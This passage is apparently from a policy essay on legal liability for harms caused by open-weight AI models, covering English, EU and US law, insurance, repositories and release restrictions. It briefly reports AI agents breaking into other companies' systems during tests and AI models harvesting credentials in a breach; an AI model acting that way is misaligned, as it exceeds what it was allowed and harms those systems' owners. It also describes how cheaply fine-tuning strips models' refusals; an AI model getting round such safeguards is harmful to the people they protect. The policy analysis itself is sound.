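| Damage | Personal injury, which both kinds of claim cover | Product liability may cover the photographs but not the money |

The tenant has a good claim against the firm. If an expert tests the original model and the firm's version, and only the firm's version produces instructions for bypassing the cut-out, the fine-tuning is the likely cause.

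The couple can win against the criminal without knowing anything about AI, since they only have to prove who attacked them. To win against the developer, they must also prove which model wrote the software, and the software may contain no sign of the model.

### Does the crime break the link to the developer?

If investigators seize the computer and find copy D on it, the developer will argue that a stranger removed the model's refusals and a criminal chose to attack the couple, so they caused the harm.

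English law probably favours the developer. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement does not bind the courts, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to *AI liability clarified*. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's conclusion that a developer is unlikely to be liable for misuse by a bad actor unless the AI was "obviously dangerous", or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The more general the model's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable.

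The exception for a power to prevent misuse fits hosted models much better than open-weight ones, because a developer that has published its weights could argue that it had no account to close. The couple would answer that the developer had complete power to prevent misuse until it released the weights. If courts looked only at the moment of misuse, a developer could reduce its liability by giving up control.

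The exception for obvious danger may help the couple more. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) links this exception to a lack of suitable safeguards. A court would then have to decide whether a model's refusals are a suitable safeguard when anyone can download the model and train them away for tens of dollars.

The couple's main reply is that the developer knew people would remove the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues had already reported thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of highly motivated malicious users, so the developer can hardly claim to be surprised. American law partly supports this reply. Under the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that many US courts follow, a third party's wrongdoing does not end a defendant's liability if the defendant's conduct was careless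 because of the risk of that wrongdoing.

But foreseeing a crime does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. Shops that sell kitchen knives, for example, know that a few buyers will stab somebody. The couple therefore also have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken.

Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, uses the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, under which a party is negligent if

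B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. When a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, B should be compared with the reduction in P × L. For a developer that spends $20 million on training, B might be $200,000, because filtering dangerous biology out of the data took O'Brien and colleagues less than 1% of the training computation. If filtering would halve a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster, it would save an expected $1 million in the first year. That is more than B, so a developer that skipped filtering would look negligent.

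The developer may reply that hardly anyone in the industry takes the precaution. In England, professionals can often defend themselves by showing that they followed a practice accepted by a responsible body of their profession, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that industry standards could come to serve the same purpose for AI. American courts defer less to common practice. In 1932 a court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs did, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and would treat how robust a developer's safeguards are as evidence of whether it took reasonable care.

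The couple's claim concerns malicious software, where filtering would also hinder defenders, so the only reliable precaution is to withhold the weights. But if a similar model was already available for download, the criminal could have used it instead, and the couple would still have lost their money. A court that asks whether the harm would have happened without the developer's carelessness may reject the claim on this ground alone. Burges Salmon notes that courts apply looser tests in some circumstances only, such as whether the defendant materially contributed to the harm. The claim is therefore stronger against the first developer to publish a dangerous capability than against later ones.

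By contrast, the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The case of the landlord's assistant is somewhere in between, because a person carried out its advice but nobody involved meant any harm.

### When the wrongdoer is missing or has no money

A court can sometimes help a victim identify a defendant. American claimants can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order a website to disclose who holds an account. English courts can make similar orders. Such an order might identify the stranger who uploaded the version without refusals, if that person gave the repository a real email address or connected from home. It would not identify the owner of copy D, who runs the model offline.

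According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a developer that blames a user for breaking its safeguards would have to prove who the user was, that the user broke them, and possibly that the safeguards were good enough. A developer that has published its weights has no logs to support its case, although a copy of the model seized from the criminal's computer would show that somebody had altered it.

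Finding the criminal may achieve little. If the couple have lost $300,000 and the criminal has only an old car and some debts, a court can order payment but nobody can collect it. Lawyers call such a person "judgment-proof". Insurance rarely helps, because few policies pay for deliberate wrongdoing. Victims and their lawyers therefore look for a richer defendant, and liability does little to deter people who can't pay. The small heating firm may be judgment-proof too if it has no insurance and the tenant needs care for life.

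*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that liability gives commercial parties an incentive to be careful but leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed. Liability does not reach copy D's owner and probably does not reach the strangers who altered and compressed the model. It would reach the developer if courts or legislators held the developer responsible for what those people did.

### The European Union's new product rules

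The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that did not state whether software was a product. Under the new law, software is a product whether people install it, download it or use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Pure information, such as an e-book or source code by itself, is not a product. The Directive does not mention model weights. A developer could argue that weights are only data, but they determine how a system behaves, and the Directive also covers intangible components.

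The deadline for putting the Directive into national law is 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier products. The weights that OpenAI published in 2025 may therefore remain under the old rules, while a boiler assistant that the firm launches in 2027 falls under the new ones.

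A directive, unlike the AI Act, generally does not let one private party sue another until national law gives effect to it. If a country misses the transposition deadline, the tenant would have to rely on the old national law and ask the court to interpret it as closely to the Directive as its wording allows. The tenant might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

#### Who pays for the boiler assistant?

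The heating firm is the manufacturer because it developed the assistant and sells it under its own name. It is also liable for defects in components that it chose to build in, including the model. The tenant can sue the model's developer as well if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. When both are liable, the tenant can recover the whole sum from either, and the one that pays can seek a share from the other under national law.

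The developer has a good defence in this example. A manufacturer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it put its product on the market, and here the original model refused to explain the bypass. A supplier of a component can also argue that the defect came from the design of the finished product. Both defences are much harder to prove if the refusal was already weak before the fine-tuning.

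The Directive makes the tenant's case easier to prove. Once the tenant presents a plausible claim, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the firm refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the tenant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

#### Modification and control

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. Unlike the AI Act's guideline for modified models, this test does not depend on how much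 computing the modification took.

Removing refusals plainly increases the risk, but it is less clear that the change was unforeseen. A developer that tests its model with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did, has foreseen this change. Under a literal reading of the legal test, the developer's careful testing could then help the person who removes the refusals avoid being treated as a manufacturer. A court could avoid that result because a recital describes the legal test more loosely and includes any change to the product's risk profile.

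The rules on control are just as awkward for open weights. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose later if the defect comes from software, updates or modifications still within its control. It has control if it can supply updates, or if it authorises or consents to a modification. A developer that hosts its model therefore stays responsible for faults that its own updates introduce. A developer that publishes its weights is less exposed to liability if it offers a corrected version and the heating firm does not install it, because the recitals exclude liability where installation is beyond the manufacturer's control.

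A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 expressly allows anyone to modify the model. If this is consent in the Directive's sense, every modification happens within the developer's control, and the developer could be liable for defects that strangers introduce. Legislators probably did not intend this. The recitals state that a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or failing to forbid it. Giving everyone general permission also seems different from approving a particular change. Still, the wording leaves a risk that a developer's lawyers could not safely ignore.

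#### Free software

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption protects a university that publishes a model for research, and probably a hobbyist who uploads a variant. If a business builds exempt software into a commercial product, the business, not the author, is liable for defects in the software. The tenant could then sue only the heating firm, even if the fault came entirely from the original weights.

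A large company that publishes weights for free has a weaker claim to the exemption. Supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge, and the company may be trying to attract customers to its paid services. The recitals define free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, which may not describe a release of weights without the training code. The company loses the exemption if it charges a price or collects personal data for all but a few purposes.

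The Directive also makes a distributor liable if the victim cannot identify a manufacturer or other liable party in the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month. Online marketplaces have the same duty if they lead consumers to think they are the seller. A repository that only stores free files may be neither a distributor nor a marketplace of this kind.

#### What the couple could claim

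The Directive covers the destruction of private data, such as the couple's photographs, but not purely financial losses, such as the loss of their savings. Fraud, one of the easiest crimes to commit with a language model, therefore falls largely outside the new rules.

The couple would also struggle to prove a defect. A third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, and the recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw. The couple could argue that refusals anyone can remove are a similar flaw, but a security flaw lets an outsider interfere with a product against its owner's wishes, and copy D's owner wanted the refusals removed. Under one recital, reasonably foreseeable use includes what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which does not cover writing software to rob people.

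### Proposals in Brussels and London

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law.

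In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a law that also covered testing and development, and compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, counts Axel Voss, also of the centre-right, among those who see gaps in the law.

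The comparison with a phone charger is a poor argument for a new law, because the product rules that take effect this month already treat AI software in much the same way. A better argument is that those rules don't cover some kinds of harm, such as financial losses, discrimination and harm to businesses. Accidents during testing are another gap, since a developer may not yet have put anything on the market. Such accidents have happened recently, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests.

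Reviving the 2022 proposal would help the tenant but do little for the couple. Its rules on disclosure and presumptions would make it easier to win against a known defendant, but they would not identify the owner of copy D. Presuming that the owner's crime caused the loss would not make the developer responsible for the loss either.

Britain has kept its own product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which was written for physical goods. Freshfields reports that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, doubts whether the Act covers AI supplied purely as software. Provisional proposals in the Commission's *Product liability*, open for consultation until 14 January 2027, would bring software and AI systems within the Act, treat a download as a form of supply, and clarify who is liable after a substantial modification. They would also let a court presume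 a defect where a claimant faced exceptional difficulty with evidence. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them. Until it does, an English tenant would rely mostly on negligence.

### American courts and Congress

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the American case closest to the position of a model's developer. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. Garcia sued the app's maker and Google, where the app's founders had worked on the underlying technology.

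In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including one against Google as a component maker. For this decision, the judge assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog, Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model, contributed technology and computing infrastructure, and taken a substantial part in integrating the model into the app, and that this integration made the app defective. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) stresses the finding of substantial participation. Google denied creating or managing the app or any component of it, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

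In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this and other cases (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*), so no court decided who was right. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The 2025 order is therefore an early ruling by one trial judge that other courts may follow or ignore.

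The ruling would help the tenant only a little. Google, as Garcia described it, resembles a developer that helps a customer build its model into a product, but a developer that uploads weights and never hears of the heating firm has taken no part in the integration. American law can still make a component's supplier liable if the component itself was defective, so the tenant would again have to show that the fault was in the original weights.

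*Garcia* concerned a hosted service. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a prominent English decision about downloadable weights, concerned intellectual property. In November 2025 the High Court held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training, because the weights did not store the photographs. It did find limited trade mark infringement where the generator reproduced Getty's watermarks, and it held the developer responsible, not the user who typed the request. But the watermarks came from the developer's choice of training data, so the reasoning does not easily extend to a danger that someone else later introduced by modifying the model.

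Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the heating firm, because it modified the model, as well as the developer. Both can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and each can still blame the other.

Members of Congress have proposed different liability rules. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be held liable as a developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead shield developers from some claims over AI tools that professionals use, provided the developers published specified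 information about the tools. A bipartisan group of senators has since called for both civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The draft SAFE AI Act might also affect liability for modified versions, depending on its final wording.

### Could AI borrow the nuclear rule?

Nuclear law avoids most arguments about who is liable by holding one operator liable, whoever was at fault. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes something similar for AI. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly and exclusively liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to buy insurance.

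Trout gives several reasons for making the insurance compulsory. A developer worth $5 billion that causes a $50 billion disaster can pay only a tenth of the damage, so the threat of liability doesn't make it careful enough. A premium makes it pay for the risk in advance. The most successful developers may also be those that most underestimate the danger, and an insurer would provide a second opinion. Insurers could also inspect developers and press them to improve, as they do with nuclear plants. In one nuclear case, the industry's own safety body told a utility's board and the regulator about warnings that had been ignored, and the chief executive lost the job.

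The argument for holding the developer liable is that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If a hosted model that 500 businesses have built into products has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $2 billion disaster, the expected loss is $2 million a year. The developer could prevent three quarters of that loss by monitoring all the traffic for $300,000. To achieve the same, the businesses would have to spend $10,000 each, or $5 million in total.

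If the developer is liable, it spends $300,000 to save $1.5 million. If the businesses are liable in equal shares, each would have to spend $10,000 to save only $3,000, so none of them spends it. Holding the developer liable is clearly better here. The table also shows what might happen after the developer publishes the weights, assuming for simplicity that the overall risk stays the same.

| Who acts | Precaution | Cost | Expected loss avoided in a year |
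|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, hosting the model | Monitoring all traffic | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| 500 businesses using the hosted model | Monitoring their own products | $5 million | $1.5 million |
| Developer, after publishing the weights | Monitoring its own service | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer, before publishing the weights | Filtering the training data | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Anonymous modifier | Not uploading a version without refusals | Almost nothing | $800,000 |

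After release, monitoring is no longer worth the cost to the developer. The modifier can then prevent harm most easily, by not uploading the modified model. But the threat of liability cannot deter a modifier whom nobody can identify. Of the parties a court can reach, the developer can still prevent harm most easily, because it can filter the training data before release. This supports holding the developer liable, but only for what it does before it publishes the model.

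Even then, liability may stop releases that do more good than harm. Suppose that publishing the filtered model is worth $5 million a year to society, but the developer earns only $500,000 of this because it gives the weights away. After paying for the filter and the remaining $1 million of expected loss, society gains $3.8 million. If the developer bears those costs, it loses $700,000 and doesn't release the model. If the chance of disaster rises to one in a hundred, the remaining expected loss is $10 million, society loses $5.2 million by the release, and the developer is right to withhold the weights. Strict liability works best for the most dangerous models, the ones that concern Trout. Htin's warning that liability for every downstream misuse "could strangle open-source development" has more force for ordinary models.

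Trout does not discuss open-weight release, and the evidence he relies on fits hosted models better. The studies he cites find that developers are the best party to hold liable when a system acts autonomously and its operator understands little about it. That finding does not cover a criminal who retrains a model and directs an attack. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) addresses misuse more directly. It points out that a nuclear operator is liable for harm by third parties if its security was inadequate, and argues that AI companies should likewise remain responsible for misuse. This comparison works well for stolen weights. It works less well for published weights, because the developer has not failed to guard them and a nuclear operator may not lawfully give its fuel to the public.

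Open weights would also be difficult to insure. A nuclear insurer can send engineers to inspect a plant every year and refuse to renew the policy if the owner neglects the plant. An insurer of open weights could examine the developer's tests before release, but afterwards it could not monitor the copies or have them repaired. The copies might outlast the developer, so cover would have to continue after the company closed, perhaps funded by a single large premium at release. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident. With open weights, there would also be disputes over which developer was responsible, since people can merge models from several developers.

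Making only the developer liable would also weaken other companies' incentives to prevent harm. The heating firm would have less reason to retest its model, and a business that sold models without refusals could leave the developer to pay for any harm they caused. An AI law could follow the nuclear treaties and let developers recover their losses from anyone who deliberately removed safeguards, but this would only help if that person or company could be identified, not if they were known only by a pseudonym.

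In Europe, a cap would also conflict with the new Directive, which forbids national laws from limiting a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The EU would have to make an exception, as it already does for nuclear accidents covered by international conventions.

Neither the tenant nor the couple would benefit from Trout's scheme, because it covers only catastrophes. Smaller harms could be covered the way some road accidents are. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on motor insurers to compensate the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. The Directive allows member states to set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable party is insolvent. A levy on large AI developers could fund a broader scheme that also covered crimes like the one against the couple. They would get some of their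 savings back without anyone having to find copy D, but the scheme would not stop copy D's owner from attacking somebody else.

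## Where can rules still take effect, and should some releases be stopped?

A compensation fund would help the retired couple only after somebody had robbed them. A rule can prevent the crime only if it applies to someone who handles the model before copy D's owner gets it, or who supplies something the owner needs. Repositories store the weights, cloud companies run models and rent out computers, and deployers put models into products. Governments can find most of these businesses, and some governments have begun to give them duties.

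### Repositories

Australia explicitly regulates model repositories. Since 22 December 2024, an industry standard has covered any "model distribution platform", an online service that makes machine-learning models available and lets users upload them. eSafety's *Registration of the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024), a fact sheet from the country's online safety regulator, lists the duties. The platform must ban the use of its service for child sexual abuse material, pro-terror material and some other extreme content. It must require uploaders to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. It must also give users a way to report models, and act on breaches.

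eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024) reports that the regulator dropped some of the earlier draft's duties for these platforms, including a duty to invest in safety technology, after hearing that some of the obligations were disproportionate and infeasible.

In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms to comply with the standard. Australians had downloaded models from such sites and used them to make abuse material, including images of real children. Hugging Face must now enforce its new terms whenever it learns of a breach, and companies that don't comply with the standard face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. GitHub disputes that it is a model distribution platform. In correspondence in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), it explains that it blocks files larger than 100 mebibytes. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model is about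 130 times that size. But a modifier can sometimes publish only the changes to a model, in a file that may be under GitHub's limit.

Hugging Face began with no public rules. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a study of three sites, dates Hugging Face's first terms of service to May 2021. They let the company remove anything it found concerning but included little else about moderation. More detailed rules followed a controversy over GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an offensive message board.

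Later research found that enforcement lagged behind the rules. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined image models that depicted identifiable people and found that none of their model cards mentioned consent. Hugging Face forbids such models without the person's consent, but it seemed to act mainly in response to complaints. A rule against models for making photorealistic pictures of minors appeared to work better, since the study found no such models.

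AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* audited Spaces, which are Hugging Face demonstrations that let people run models in a browser. Only 3% of the audited Spaces showed any sign of checking their output. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those tried to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. A letter to Hugging Face's chief executive, on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites the same audit and adds that none of the nearly 500 Spaces checked what users typed or uploaded. Spaces are much easier to moderate than downloaded models because they run on servers that somebody can monitor.

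When one site does enforce its rules, users may move the models to another. In May 2025 the image-model repository Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, under pressure from payment companies. Users saved about 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Text models also spread across sites. A third of the models without safeguards that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other sites, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope, which Chinese companies run.

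*Monet* (2026), a study of image models hosted on eight repositories and tailored to harmful services, proposes that repositories tell one another which models they have removed and share the files' digital fingerprints. Sharing fingerprints would catch exact copies, but compressing a model changes its fingerprint, so the repositories would also need to trace related models.

Copy D's owner downloaded the model from a repository, and might not have been able to if the model had been removed sooner. Now that the file is on a private computer, the repository can do nothing about it.

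### Companies that run models for others

Many businesses pay another company to run an open-weight model for them on its servers, as with copy B. The law firm Cooley's guide *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) calls these companies managed inference providers and notes that they may offer contractual protections and established security controls. A law could require them to identify customers, filter requests, investigate signs of abuse and close accounts.

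Australia's standard sets a similar requirement for online services that generate material without sufficient controls. These services must try to detect known child sexual abuse material and pro-terror material, for instance in users' prompts, and must regularly test their models. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company whose three "nudify" services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. The company then blocked access from Australia, but people elsewhere could still use the services.

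In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that companies providing access to models may be able to prevent misuse most cheaply, because they can see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests. Stout is mainly concerned with rivals copying American developers' models through an API, but the argument applies equally to the cloud company that provides access to copy B. It does not apply to copy D, because the owner runs the model without such a company.

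### Sellers of computing power

A cloud company may also rent out bare machines and let customers load whatever software they like. It then knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but may not know which model they are running. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could aid cyberattacks.

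Such reports would show who was training the most powerful models, but not who was removing their refusals. At the speed assumed earlier for OpenAI's chips, reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 57 million chip-hours. The hostile training that O'Brien and colleagues tried took 34 chip-hours and would look like any other small job. *Monet* therefore suggests that cloud services designed for training models should vet the training data and the finished model before the customer publishes it. They would have to inspect a great deal of confidential business data to find a few offenders.

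Cloud companies matter more for very large models. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight, which is about thirty times the memory that OpenAI's smaller model needs. Most people would have to rent a server to run it. Copy D's owner avoids this by choosing a less capable model that is small enough for a home computer. The protection that cloud companies can provide will weaken as small models improve.

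### Deployers and users

Because deployers set a model's permissions, a rule could require them to keep logs, run new tests after fine-tuning and have a person approve irreversible actions. The EU will require human oversight and logs for high-risk systems from December 2027. These duties suit the heating firm that uses copy C, but they are unlikely to restrain the owner of copy D, who gives the model whatever permissions the crime requires and has no reason to keep a log.

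Criminal law does apply to that owner, and police can often find a hacker without knowing what software the hacker used. Uren describes the prosecution of Scattered Spider, a loose group of young hackers whom the US Justice Department links to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. In July 2026 a British court sentenced two members, aged 18 and 20, to five and a half years each for a 2024 attack on London's transport authority. The case did not depend on AI, and an offender who used copy D could leave the same kinds of evidence.

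But almost two years passed between that attack and the sentences. An expert whom Uren cites says that the FBI does not arrest juvenile hackers because there is no federal juvenile system, and that teenagers are hard to deter. Criminal law can punish the owner of copy D if investigators succeed, but it may do little to deter somebody who does not expect to be caught.

### Should responsibility follow control?

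Buytaert would give each party duties over the decisions it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, distributors for showing where a file came from and that nobody had tampered with it, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert once wanted a software regulator something like America's drug regulator, but now prefers a comparison with road safety, where each rule applies to somebody who could have prevented the harm. Manufacturers certify cars, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer may be liable for a later crash.

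The principle works well for copies A to C. It explains why the cloud company should watch the traffic it can see and why the heating firm should test a model it has altered. It also doesn't make a developer responsible for a database permission that somebody else granted.

Its weakness is copy D, because only the owner controls the file once they have it, and a duty has little effect on an owner nobody can identify. Buytaert founded Drupal, free software for building websites, and compares open weights with it. The Drupal project is not responsible when somebody builds a fraudulent site with it, because the site's owner controls the content. But unlike copy D, which can run offline, a fraudulent website has to be online for victims to see it, so an investigator can trace its address or ask the hosting company to remove it.

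The principle that responsibility follows control could be repaired by considering control over time. Before release, the developer controls every copy and whether strangers can make more. Buytaert accepts that for a model that made catastrophic harm much easier, the release could be "the last moment anyone had meaningful control". Much of the responsibility would then come from the decision to publish.

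### Why restrict a release?

The main reason to stop some releases is that nobody can undo them, whereas a developer that wrongly withholds a model can still publish it a year later, having lost a year of benefits. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in Tech Policy Press that mandatory safety reviews would be ineffective unless governments could ban models that failed them.

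Leaving the decision to developers also produces inconsistent results. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its hosted model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. That July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous in that respect, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check.

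How long a dangerous ability stays only on company servers depends on how far open-weight models trail hosted ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, measured this gap for hacking. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The gap was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

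AISI calls this gap preparation time, in which defenders can use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar help without safeguards. The safeguards in the open-weight models barely affected the tests. A run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with the hosted models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

The simulated networks behind the estimate had no defenders to notice an intruder, and AISI regards the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it did not tune its setup for them. Most importantly, two hosted models had made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI did not predict whether open-weight models would match those as quickly. A later joint test with the US government suggests that open-weight models had not caught up. Moonshot's Kimi K3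 set a new record for open-weight models but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in developing attacks on a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Months of delay are a poor measure of the gap when progress is uneven, and neither test covers biology.

### Why leave publication alone?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a practical argument for open weights. AI models got in through a malicious dataset and collected passwords and similar credentials. After hosted models blocked the work of analysing the attack, the company's staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that, because GLM-5.2 ran on the company's own servers, none of those credentials left the company during the analysis.

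Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to test a capable model and have it ready to run on their own machines before an attack. A provider could also solve part of the problem by checking who its customers are and relaxing the filters for genuine investigators, though it would still receive the confidential data. The incident shows that a model as capable as GLM-5.2, which is already public, is valuable to defenders, but it is weaker evidence on whether a much more powerful model would help them more than attackers.

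Privacy matters outside emergencies too. A hospital that runs a model itself does not have to send patients' records to another company. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, they also face less competition and can charge more, and a customer that has built its business on one company's model cannot easily switch.

An American ban on American releases would leave Chinese models online, and Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Since early 2025 observers have predicted that Beijing would end such releases, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that they have continued. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but in the same speech he also called for security and controllability. Webster thinks China has not decided how to balance these goals. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*,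 warns that China gives away the weights to sell the technology around them and make other countries dependent on it.

### The industry letter and the replies

By the end of July 2026, more than 230 organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, had signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter organised by Nvidia. The letter concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but opposes a ban. It argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and repair weaknesses in a model they can examine. It adds that hosted models can fail too, and that if a few companies control them all, one failure affects many people. The letter asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund computing power and test tools for start-ups and researchers.

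Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that it had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead supported stricter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

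Amodei also disputed the letter's claim about defence. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years. Defence may be easier in computer security, where a programmer can sometimes repair a flaw within hours. Amodei wants tests to settle such questions before release, but acknowledges that they would work only if China took part.

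Critics suspected a commercial motive. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks thinks closer scrutiny of open models could become "regulatory capture", in which rules meant for safety protect the largest companies from competitors. Masnick accused Anthropic of claiming to oppose a ban while wanting to forbid everything that makes open-weight models good, and argued that restrictions would lead the world to build on Chinese technology instead.

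The objection has some force, because a test that applies equally to open and closed models can have unequal results. If two models could both help someone build a weapon, the hosted one might pass because of its filters and account checks, while the open-weight one would fail because anyone can remove its refusals. For models this capable, mandatory testing would amount to a ban on publishing the weights. A ban may be the right result, but supporters of testing should acknowledge that effect. Supporters of open weights have interests of their own. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips.

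### How much danger does a release add?

Much of this disagreement is about marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. In symbols,

marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without it)

where R is the expected harm. If criminals would carry out 1,000 serious intrusions next year with existing tools, and 1,040 if a developer published its model, the release adds 40. The other 1,000 are not a reason to stop it.

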